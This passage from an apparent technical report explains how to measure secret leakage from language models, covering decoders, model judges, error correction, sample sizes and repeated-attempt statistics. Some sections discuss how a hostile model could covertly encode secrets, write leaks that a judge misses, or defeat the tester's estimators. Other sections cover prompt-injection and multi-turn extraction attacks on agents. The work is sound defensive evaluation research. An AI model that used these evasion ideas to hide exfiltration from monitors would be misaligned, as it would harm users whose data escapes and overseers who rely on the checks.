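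The only remaining error comes from the limited number of runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide their scores by the length of each list, so the scores are not quite these probabilities, but a tester with the weights could compute the exact probabilities for a small set of secrets. The result would apply only to the messages she tested, so it would not account for a hidden trigger that never appeared in them.

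### Secret words in stories

Numbers are easy to score, but most of the 40 sensitive items are not numbers. The story experiment in *Can You Keep a Secret?* used 15 ordinary words, such as "violin", "patience" and "invoice". The guesser saw two stories and chose the one that belonged to a given word. It was not trained on examples, so a trained decoder might do better.

When DeepSeek V3.2 saw each pair of stories in only one order, it chose the first story 76% of the time. This bias could have distorted the results, so the experiment presented every pair in both orders. A guesser that always picks the first story then scores exactly 50%.

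Larger models leaked more:

| Model family | Size (billions of parameters) | Correct guesses (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 and 8 | No detectable leakage |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 and 27 | 83–84% |

The paper's explanation is that larger models attend more closely to their instructions and write more varied text, which gives a secret more chances to influence what they write. Fairoze and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tracked one open model through its training. The decoder's cross-entropy for two-digit secrets fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits for the final version. Finding no leakage in a small model is therefore weak evidence that its larger successor won't leak.

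Varied text matters here, as it did for the number lists. Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

When the instructions told models to avoid anything associated with the word, the guesser usually scored below 50%, and only 8.8% with GPT-5.4. An observer who expects this can reverse every answer and be right 91.2% of the time, so at least 0.87 bits leak about which of the two words it was. GPT-5.4 nano's below-chance score on unseen digits could have come from the split, but here the guesser had no training data to mislead it. The observer has to know in advance that the answers need reversing, because reversing them after seeing which way works better would make pure noise look like a leak.

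The measured leak also depended on which model read the stories. DeepSeek V3.2 picked the right story 78% of the time when it read its own stories, while Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right one 87% of the time from the same set. The stories leaked the same amount in both cases, so Opus's higher accuracy only raised the lower bound on the leak.

The 420 trials per model provide less evidence than 420 independent trials would. The 15 words form 105 pairs, and the guesser answered four versions of the question about each pair, so the trials are far from independent. With common nouns drawn from a frequency list, accuracy for the leaky models fell to between 60% and 70%.

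### Estimating leakage from samples

Statisticians have general methods for estimating any system's leakage from pairs of secrets and outputs. The simplest is to count how often each output follows each secret, fill in the leakage table with those frequencies, and calculate the mutual information.

With limited data, this method overstates leakage, because chance differences between the rows look like dependence on the secret. Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, discuss an approximate correction. With S possible secrets, N possible outputs and n runs, the estimate is too high by about

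(S − 1) × (N − 1) ÷ 2n

in natural logarithms, and 1.44 times that in bits. Suppose the office plants two-digit secrets and watches the contractor's five filing outcomes over 1,000 runs. A model that leaks nothing would appear to leak 0.29 bits per message, so the tester should subtract that amount.

The correction fails when some outputs are very rare or never occur with some secrets. Biondi and colleagues show that LeakWatch, a widely used tool, gives wrong results in such cases. They derive a more general correction and recommend at least 4 × S × N runs, which is 2,000 in this example and would be 20 billion for the nine-digit identity number. They also warn that small samples miss rare events, and a hostile model could leak only during those events.

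Estimating leakage by counting how often each secret and reply occur together does not work for free text. Almost every reply is different, so each one appears in the table with only one secret, and the estimate is complete leakage even if the model ignored the secret.

A decoder tested on new data errs by underestimating leakage, which is the safer error for a lower bound. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates leakage from the error rate of simple classifiers. One of these guesses the secret paired with the most similar output in the training data. On real location data hidden by random noise, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. A counting tool estimated 2.59 bits, and F-BLEAU estimated 1.86.

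Using similarity between outputs can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, the counting method needed about 35,000 examples to get within 5% of the true error rate, and the classifier needed 333. For a noisier system of the same size, both needed about 153,000. Counting needed the fewest examples in a system built so that neighbouring outputs always belonged to different secrets, because similarity was misleading there.

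No method of estimating leakage can be the fastest for every system. Cherubin and colleagues derive this from the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, which states that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible systems. Their estimators all reach the right answer with unlimited data, but none guarantees how close it will be after a given number of samples. They suggest running several and keeping the one that settles first. That is sensible for ordinary systems, but a hostile model could use a code on which all of the tester's methods are slow, since it can behave like the deliberately misleading system that Cherubin and colleagues built.

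They also argue that a classifier's success demonstrates a working attack. Their method found a signal in response times from electronic passports in two cases where an older tool had found no evidence of leakage. The classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only about 1,000 examples, the 51% could easily be luck.

Neural networks can also estimate mutual information directly, as in the experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) reports that one popular estimator can in principle reach the exact value but has high variance, and that a lower-variance alternative can still drift from that value when data are scarce. A decoder's success rate is easier for others to check than these estimates.

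### From cooperative models to hostile ones

As far as anyone knows, the models in the number and story experiments were trying to keep their secrets. A fully compromised model could follow any rule, including the one these models follow by accident. A lower bound on leakage measured on a cooperative model is therefore also a lower bound for the worst case, provided that the context, requests and channels stay the same. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked at least 13 bits of a four-digit secret despite instructions to hide it, so a hostile model in the same set-up could leak at least that much.

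A low score from an ordinary model doesn't carry over to a hostile one in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the first digit of the PIN from Qwen3-8B's internal state with 97.8% accuracy as the model began its list. The digit was available to the model when it wrote the list, but its ordinary behaviour revealed only part of that information, and a hostile model might deliberately leak the rest.

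A score for one channel also doesn't apply to another. The contractor learns at most 2.32 bits per message from the folders, no matter how much the model leaks through lists and stories.

Accidental leaks are also a poor guide to how much a hostile model could send. Twenty lists from Qwen3-8B revealed about 12 bits, while a single 500-token reply can carry up to 8,300 bits. Testers need a scripted sender to get closer to the worst case. But even a small accidental leak can refute a calculated limit. For example, a supplier's claim that at most one bit can escape per reply is wrong if a decoder reliably recovers two.

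## Deciding whether an output contains a leak

The office's 6% exposure rate depends on one judge's reading of 100 replies, and another scorer could have produced a different figure from the same text. There are four main ways to score an output:

| Scorer | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Would another team get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | The value as the mailbox states it | Any change of format or wording | Almost nothing | Yes, from the same replies |
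| Near-copy search | Reformatted or slightly altered values | Paraphrases and hints | Almost nothing once someone has written the rules | Yes, with the same rules |
| Human or model judge | Paraphrases and hints too | Patterns that no reader would notice | A model call or a few minutes of someone's time per reply | Roughly, if the instructions are clear |
| Trained decoder | Any pattern it has learned that varies with the secret | Patterns it hasn't learned | Usually thousands of replies to train on | Only with the same model and a similar decoder |

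### Searching for the value

How much an exact search misses depends on the task. For *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), people labelled 200 outputs and judged that 100 disclosed something sensitive. An exact search found 88 of those 100. But most of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified were rewordings, which an exact search can't find. It also can't find leaks of the yes/no medical fact, which has no fixed string to look for.

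A near-copy search first removes differences that don't matter. For numbers, *PrivDrift* (2026) strips everything except digits from both the secret and the reply, so spaces and dashes can't hide a match. However, this also joins unrelated numbers. Suppose a reply contains 200 digits in dates, prices and phone numbers. Joined up, they contain 197 overlapping groups of four digits. If the digits were random, about 2% of such replies would contain the alarm PIN by chance, but only about one in five million would contain the nine-digit identity number.

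Searching for a secret's format instead of its value causes many more false alarms. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) scored 26,854 outputs from tests in which models might reveal secret 16-character codes. One detector flagged anything that looked like such a code. It found all 6,426 real leaks, but it also flagged 4,974 outputs containing the wrong characters, so only 56% of its flags were correct. A tester who planted the secret can avoid these false alarms by checking for its value. A filter on live mail may have only the format to search for, but some formats include a way to rule out false matches. For example, the scoring method in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counts a possible card number only if its check digit is valid.

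### Leaks that survive a near-copy filter

The near-copy filter in the PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues was stricter than most searches. For a PIN with four different digits, it ruled out the 24 arrangements of those digits and the 36 numbers that differ from the PIN in one digit, a total of 60 of the 10,000 possible values.

The filter reduced the observer's accuracy in the five-way test only from 77.2% to a little over 73%, still far above the 20% expected by chance. Only about 2% of the lists had contained an exact copy of the PIN, so most of the signal must have come from the other numbers. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that the output contains no recognisable copy of the value.

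### How far to trust a judge

Judges are most accurate when they have a clear rule. Guo and colleagues gave a model judge an explicit list of protected facts for each task and had it point to the leaked text. In 46 of 50 cases, it agreed with human annotators about whether a task involved a leak. In *CI-Work*, the judge matched the majority view of three people 88% of the time. It rarely flagged a leak that wasn't there but missed some subtle disclosures, so the benchmark's leakage rates are probably a little low.

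A percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two judges who both usually answer "yes" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) tested software that removes sensitive details from text before an agent reads it, and used a model to judge whether a reader could still infer particular facts from what remained. For 102 items, a person answered the same question without seeing the judge's verdict. The two agreed 58.8% of the time. The judge's answer was yes for 81.4% of the items and the person's for 57.8%, and at those rates chance alone would produce 54.9% agreement. Kappa was therefore only 0.09 between the judge and the person, compared with 0.74 between that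 person and a second who worked independently.

A count of overlapping words also agreed poorly with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.25. Both automated scores suggested that the software had hardly reduced what a reader could infer, while the human labels showed a fall from 100% of facts to between 24% and 53%, depending on the method of removal. The word count and the judge gave similar results, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the mistake. A larger judge reached a kappa of 0.49, still well below a second person's agreement with the human labels.

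People don't always agree either. Reviewers checking documents for *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy detectors, agreed on only 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.20. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the others, as it was there, but disagreement on 30% of documents is a lot for labels meant to serve as the correct answers. One remedy is to publish worked examples along with the rule. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), every pair of model judges agreed more often after seeing how people had annotated other responses to the same scenario.

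### A judge and a decoder on the same letters

Fairoze and colleagues directly compared a judge and a decoder in their test on users' memories. Each had to tell from routine texts by Claude Opus 4.6 whether a given memory had been in the model's context. The judge was another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which looked for explicit mentions of the memory.

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the memory present that the scorer labels "present". The false-positive rate is the share of cases with the memory absent that it labels "present". The advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A scorer that ignores the text and guesses has an advantage of zero, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1.

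| | Judge | Decoder | Decoder at the judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 8.2% | 63.8% | 14.0% |
| False-positive rate | 2.4% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Advantage | 0.058 | 0.319 | 0.116 |

The decoder's advantage is more than five times the judge's, so the texts revealed much more about the context than the judge detected. However, a good part of the gap comes from the decoder's lower threshold for answering "present". At the judge's false alarm rate, the decoder's advantage is only twice the judge's.

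The judge also had a narrower task. If a letter never mentions a memory, "no disclosure" is the correct label, but this test counts it as a miss. The 8.2% therefore doesn't measure how well the judge finds ordinary disclosures. Still, the decoder recovered information from the texts that a search for explicit mentions could not.

The office can use the decoder to show that the letters as a group leak, but not to choose which ones to hold back, because it wrongly flags nearly a third of clean letters. The judge can identify a sentence for someone to remove.

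A decoder also has to suit the model. In the one-digit test on real users' requests, the decoder that worked best on Claude Opus 4.6 used the meaning of replies. It did no better than chance on GPT-5.4, which leaked through the length of its replies. A team that tried only the meaning-based decoder would have missed GPT-5.4's leak. Trying several decoders is affordable for short secrets, but the cost rises quickly as the secret gets longer. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that collecting training replies costs from $1.39 for a minimal two-digit test of GPT-5.4 nano to $33,374 for an eight-digit test of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

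### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the office's judge catches 80% of leaking replies and correctly passes 98% of clean ones. Its true-positive rate is then 80% and its false-positive rate 2%. The flagged replies include some false alarms and leave out some leaks:

flagged rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

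true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

With 6 replies flagged out of 100, this is (6% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or about 5.1%. On average, about four of the six flags would be real leaks and two false alarms, and the judge would have missed one other leak. If the judge had flagged fewer than 2% of the replies, the formula would give a negative number, and the office should report an estimate of zero.

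False alarms matter much more when leaks are rare. If 0.5% of replies contained leaks, the judge would correctly flag 0.4% of all replies and wrongly flag 1.99%. About 83% of its flags would then be false alarms, and without correction the measured leak rate would be 2.39%, nearly five times the true rate.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gives a medical example of the same effect. A human annotator checked a judge's verdicts on 300 outputs. The judge missed no diagnoses and wrongly flagged only about 7% of the outputs that didn't contain one, but those 19 errors made up 37% of its 51 flags. In 15 of the 19, the judge relied on a mention of symptoms alone.

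The correction divides by the judge's advantage, so it works badly for weak judges. The office's judge has an advantage of 0.78, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the corrected rate by 1.3 points. With an advantage of 0.058, the same error would change it by 17 points.

### Measuring the error rates

To find the two error rates, the office needs replies that people have already labelled as leaking or clean. It can take these steps:

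1. Write down what counts as a leak, with examples of verbatim, partial and inferable disclosure.
2. Collect replies from the model under test, including enough leaking ones to measure how many the judge misses.
3. Have two people label the replies without seeing each other's answers or the judge's, and settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand.
4. Run the judge on the same replies, with the same instructions as in the real test, and calculate both rates.

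Leaking replies may be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. The tester can instead sample flagged and unflagged replies separately, as Ma and colleagues did when they checked another benchmark's judge, and then correct for the different sampling rates. If people read every flagged reply but only half of the unflagged ones, each leak found among the unflagged replies counts twice. The tester can also write some leaking replies by hand, although these may be easier to catch than real ones.

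*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the test and the labelled set. If the office had measured its judge on 50 leaking and 250 clean replies, 6 flags in 100 runs would give a 95% interval for the true rate of zero to about 14%. If the judge instead flagged 6% of a month's 6,000 replies, the interval would be about 2.3% to 7.4%. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the labelled set, so adding more runs would hardly help. When leaks are rare, most of the labelled replies should be clean, because a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect on the estimated leak rate. For this judge, the paper's rule gives roughly five clean replies for every leaking one.

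Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can give wrong results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with exam questions instead of leaks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 3 even further behind, at 21.8 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, with an advantage of 0.18 compared with 0.53 for Qwen 2.5.

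Lee and colleagues recommend the formula above because it still works if leaks are more common in the labelled set than in the test. Fiedler recommends a different method, which gave steadier results. It starts with the labelled replies and uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to refine the estimate. This method needs labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when leaks are more common in one set than in the other. An office that can label a random sample of its own test replies should probably use Fiedler's method. If it had to collect leaking examples separately, the formula is safer.

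With either method, Fiedler recommends reporting whether the result is raw or corrected, how many labels it uses, whether those labels come from the same model, and the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. If the judge is weak, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction that gives the most convenient answer.

### When the sender writes to pass the judge

The formula assumes that the judge catches the same share of leaks in the test as in the labelled set. This is plausible when an honest model makes careless mistakes in both, but a fully compromised model can choose the kinds of leak that the judge misses.

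Suppose the judge catches only 10% of such a model's leaks and wrongly flags 2% of clean replies. If it flags 6 of 100 replies, the implied leak rate is (6% − 2%) ÷ (10% − 2%), or 50%. The office would report 5.1%, because it would be using the 80% catch rate it measured on ordinary replies. If the judge caught none of the leaks, its only flags would be false alarms, and the corrected rate would be about zero however much the model leaked.

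Ma and colleagues measured a similar drop in the performance of software that detects identifiers. In ordinary documents, their best detector left 8.1% of the identifiers exposed. After they rewrote the documents to evade detection, it left between 45.5% and 72.9% exposed in the worst cases. None of the detectors they tried withstood all eight kinds of rewriting.

More labelled examples of evasion would improve the judge, but they wouldn't make its error rates reliable, because the sender could switch to a method that isn't among the examples. Feng and Stiller build this limit into their definition of a leak. They count only what a fixed, efficient program can recognise, and they state that any other leakage is outside their model. The office can do the same by reporting "no leak that these scorers could recognise". For a model it assumes to be hostile, it should give the confirmed leaks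 as a minimum and leave out the corrected rate. Any maximum has to come from the design of the interface.

### Combining the scorers

Evaluations often run the scorer that needs the least compute first and pass only the replies it doesn't flag to the next one. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* credits each leak to the first method that detects it, which avoids counting a leak twice. *PrivDrift* sends a reply to its judge only if the search finds nothing, and reports the search's results separately because the judge adds errors of its own.

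This saves money, but nobody learns whether the judge would have caught the leaks that the search had already found. In a test of a few hundred replies, it is worth running the searches and the judge on everything. The office could use this rule:

1. Count a reply as a confirmed leak if a search finds the planted value and a person rules out coincidence, or if two people agree with the judge's flag.
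2. Have people read a random sample of the replies that nothing flagged, and report any leaks they find there separately.
3. Test a decoder on all the replies, with shuffled labels as a control, and report its result as leakage from the whole set. Don't use its guesses to label individual replies.
4. Publish how many replies each scorer flagged, how many flags people rejected, and which leaks only one scorer found.

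Applied to the 100 runs, the rule might produce a report like this:

The judge flagged 6 replies. Exact search found 2 of these, and the near-copy search found 1 more. Human reviewers confirmed all 3 as leaks, along with 1 of the judge's other 3 flags, for a total of 4. They found no leaks in a random 47 of the 94 unflagged replies. In a separate test of 2,000 replies, a coin toss set the medical fact, and a decoder guessed it correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the shuffled control. Reviewers found no mention of the condition in any of those replies.

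The last two sentences don't contradict each other. The replies gave away something about the employee's health, although no reader could say where.

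## Sample size, repeated attempts and reproducibility

In the office's test, the judge flagged 6 replies in 100 runs. Another 100 runs of the same assistant might produce 3 flags or 10, because the model's output is partly random. The office should therefore report a range along with the 6%.

### How much 100 runs can show

For k leaks in n independent runs, let p = k ÷ n. Wilson's formula, a standard choice, gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

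(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 6 flags in 100 runs, the interval is 2.8% to 12.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. At 200 messages a day, the judge would flag about 6 to 25 replies. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample, and correcting for the judge's mistakes makes it wider.

A model may also leak information even if no leaks appear in testing. If the true leak rate is r, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be almost 1%, which is about two leaking replies a day if the model gives 200. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. No number of clean runs is enough if a hostile model behaves well during tests.

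If one model leaks information in 6% of runs and another in 3%, a tester needs about 750 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Ten outputs about one secret

These formulas assume independent runs. Suppose the tester plants 100 secrets and collects ten replies about each. A model that hides one secret badly will probably leak it in several of the ten replies, so the 1,000 replies contain less evidence than single replies about 1,000 different secrets. A common adjustment is

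effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of replies per secret and ρ is the correlation between replies about the same secret. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 replies are worth about 182 independent ones. The interval for a 6% leak rate is then 3.4% to 10.4%, instead of 4.7% to 7.6%. A tester who doesn't know ρ can count each secret once, as leaked or not.

The right unit to count depends on the question. Ten replies about the same secret are good evidence about that secret, but they count as one case when the tester wants to know about secrets in general. The same applies to repeated runs of a test scenario. For its system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 1,600 scenarios twice each and published 95% intervals. If both runs of a scenario always gave the same result, an interval that treated all 3,200 runs as independent would be about 30% too narrow.

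Trying many methods and reporting only the best score can overstate leakage. Suppose a model leaks nothing, and a tester tries 18 prompts with six decoders on 100 one-digit secrets. Each of the 108 combinations should score about 10%, but if their results are independent, the best will typically score about 18% by chance. Testing the best combination again on secrets that weren't used to choose it, as in the planted-secret test, avoids this problem.

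Significance tests need the same care, because when many are run, some will probably pass by luck. Fairoze and colleagues reported results on real users' requests for 42 combinations of model and decoding method, and marked those that beat chance at the 5% level. If nothing leaked, about two would pass by luck, but 34 did. Luck therefore can't explain the overall result, though it might explain one or two of the weakest scores.

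### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A 0.1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 1,000 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which examines tests of attacks that make models break their rules, gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt. The chance of at least one success grows to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, although the model is equally weak throughout.

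Even if 300 attempts produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be just under 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

False alarms accumulate the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean replies has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 attempts. If a test counts an attack as successful after a single flag, someone should read the flagged reply.

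*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, under which an attack counts only if every attempt succeeds. This helps measure how reliable an attack is. The office instead needs the chance of at least one success, because one leak is enough to expose the identity number.

### Estimating leakage over many samples

Some repeated-sampling methods come from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular facts from a trained model. Testers usually checked only the answer a model gives when it picks the most probable token at every step. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) showed that models that passed this check could still reveal the removed information when they sampled their answers at random, as most deployed models do.

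They proposed sampling n answers to a prompt, counting the leaks, and calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks. They used the Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934. If no answers leak, it gives the same 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as before. For 6 leaks in 100 answers it gives 11.5%, a little less than the upper end of the Wilson interval, mainly because it allows for error in only one direction.

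Leaks can also be partial, so Scholten and colleagues gave a second bound for answers scored from 0 to 1. With 95% confidence, the chance that an answer scores above a threshold is at most the observed share of answers above it plus √(ln 20 ÷ 2n). This bound holds for every threshold at once, but it needs far more data than the first. With 300 answers the added margin is 7.1 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes about 15,000 answers. A tester who fixes one threshold in advance can use the first bound instead.

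Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, objected that this work averaged leakage over single answers instead of asking how it grows with repeated sampling. The objection is only partly fair, since anyone can put the 2024 bound for a prompt into the formula for repeated attempts. Their own measure is the expected leakage of the worst of k answers. If c of n sampled answers leak, the estimated chance that k answers include at least one leak is

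1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 4 leaks in 200 answers, the chance for 50 answers is 69%. In almost all of their experiments, leakage rose sharply with k.

One of their examples also shows the need for a control. The models were supposed to forget a news story in which bus route 666 became 669. One unlearned model's most probable answer was an unrelated sentence, but the worst of its 64 sampled answers contained 669. A model retrained without the story also gave 669 in the worst of its 64 answers, presumably by guessing. The more answers a tester samples, the more likely it is that a model that doesn't know the right answer will guess it.

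The estimate from *Leak@k* can't go beyond the number of answers sampled. To predict further, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that each harmful request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The success rate after N attempts is then approximately

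1 − (1 − success rate after n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α,

where α comes from the data. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% should succeed within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was worse than another on a single attempt but better by 15 attempts, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong. α depends on the requests, the attack, the model and the judge, so the office can't use a published value.

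Published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show why it is inaccurate to assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card, a prompt injection against a system with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would reach 86% after ten attempts. The chance must therefore vary between attacks, with some working easily and others hardly ever.

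In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Opus 4.6 is several releases old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current models. However, the difference between the two environments is a reason to report their rates separately.

### Disclosure over a long conversation

In a conversation, the attacker can use each answer to plan the next question, so the attempts aren't independent. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) studies this with an audit called CMPL (Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage). One model plays an agent that has a task, a person's private record, and labels showing which entries it may disclose. A second model has up to 100 turns to extract a forbidden entry. A third, which knows the entry, checks after every turn whether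 it has leaked.

In one scenario, the agent verifies an insurance claim for a hospital, and the attacker wants the patient's family medical history. An attacker that planned several steps ahead obtained the history for 65% of patients, and one that planned only its next move obtained it for 75%. A single-message attack, repeated 100 times, succeeded for 15%, and an older conversational attack succeeded for 55%.

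Each of these percentages comes from only 20 patients. The interval is 53% to 89% for the 75% result and 34% to 74% for the 55% result, so the lead over the older conversational attack could be due to chance. The evidence is better in a second scenario, where the agent schedules a job interview. Both older attacks failed every time in that scenario, while the new ones extracted confidential meetings or other job interviews in 35% to 55% of cases.

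To show how the risk changes, Das and colleagues take the share of conversations that have leaked by turn t, P(t), and calculate the constant risk per turn that would produce it:

γ(t) = 1 − (1 − P(t))^(1/t).

In the test on confidential meetings, this figure peaked at around 10 to 20 turns for the attacker that planned ahead. For the other attacker, it started high and then fell.

γ is an average over all the turns so far, so it can fall without long conversations being any safer. Suppose 35% of conversations have leaked by turn 15 and no others leak later. Then γ is 2.8% at turn 15 and 0.4% at turn 100, although the total stays at 35%. Applying the 2.8% to all 100 turns would predict a total of 94%. A tester should therefore publish the cumulative share at each turn and avoid extrapolating from short conversations.

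Short conversations can also miss leaks. Without an attacker, the agents usually finished their tasks in two to five turns and leaked nothing. Results also depend on the attacker's model. The success rate of the attacker that planned ahead rose from 55% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 90% with a 70-billion-parameter one. These models are now old, so a current attacker would probably do better against the same agent.

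### One test, two institutes

Few leakage tests have been repeated independently. In June 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes published a leakage test that they had run in parallel (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The test used 12 ordinary tasks with no outside attacker. Singapore wrote six, two on employee onboarding and one each on scheduling a meeting, tracking a delivery, handling a refund and technical support. Korea's six were reporting security flaws, moving configuration files to a public repository, passing a customer's details to two partners, booking a flight, publishing a progress report and writing a public help page.

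The tasks covered five types of risk:

- failing to recognise that data is sensitive
- sending it to the wrong audience
- breaking an explicit rule about sharing
- retrieving or passing on more than the task needs
- using systems or records outside the task

The institutes started with the first three and added the last two after seeing what the agents did.

Both institutes tested the same three agents ten times on every task, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and judged the results, using 5 to 15 specific yes/no criteria per task. The rest of the set-up differed. Singapore used its own software, local or imitation tools, and a limit of 60 steps. Korea used a system based on the UK institute's Inspect framework, local or live tools, and a limit of 150 messages. Singapore's agents talked to the simulated user directly, while Korea's had to call the user as a tool.

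The table gives the number of runs that met every criterion:

| Tasks | Agent | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 31 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore's | B | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore's | C | 33 of 60 | 28 of 59 | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
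| Korea's | A | 26 of 56 | 22 of 55 | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Korea's | B | 33 of 55 | 27 of 51 | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| Korea's | C | 19 of 52 | 19 of 50 | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

The institutes agreed well on safety. Their rates of fully safe runs differed by at most 7.5 percentage points, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 18. Both found that agent B was the safest and that agents could complete a task correctly but unsafely. In the delivery task, for example, a pushy customer asks who supplies a laptop and at what price. In Singapore's runs, agents A and C met every correctness criterion but were never fully safe, and Korea's results were much the same.

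Baek and colleagues report that a higher proportion of runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore than in Korea. On Korea's tasks, the difference comes mostly from the denominators, because Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit the limit and Korea excluded none. If those 17 runs count as failures, the totals out of 60 are nearly identical, at 12, 20 and 10 in Singapore and 12, 19 and 11 in Korea.

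Agent B's results on Singapore's tasks are harder to explain, with 35 successes in one set-up and 21 in the other. Luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 comparisons. B was almost always safe in both set-ups, so the gap comes from how often it completed the task correctly. On Korea's tasks, Singapore ranked B as the most accurate agent, while Korea ranked A first. Software, tools, limits and user interaction all differed at once, so nobody can tell which was responsible. Changing one at a time would show this.

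The share of safety criteria that never applied also differed. For agent C on Korea's tasks, it was 2.5% in Singapore and 19.1% in Korea, where C more often failed before reaching a risky step. These criteria don't count towards the safety score, so an agent can look safe because it did little. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues without their sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The judge called this safe, but a human reviewer said the run hadn't tested safety. Reviewers checked about a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's.

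The simulated users added variation too. One confirmed flight details that didn't exist, and the agent then continued as if the booking were real. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting as an assistant, mostly with agent B.

Outsiders can check some of the paper's figures because it gives counts as well as percentages. For instance, it lists agent A's safety score on Singapore's tasks as 80.0%, but the counts beside it, 242 of 284, work out to 85.2%. But the paper doesn't name the agents, so nobody outside the institutes can repeat the test on the same models.

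### Why a result may not repeat

Random sampling alone will change the text between runs. Fairoze and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, at which the model draws each token according to its probability. For their main results, they divided the secrets into training and test groups only once. Using more secrets and several divisions reduces the variation, and an interval shows how much is left. The interval applies only to the tested conditions, not to a different prompt or tool.

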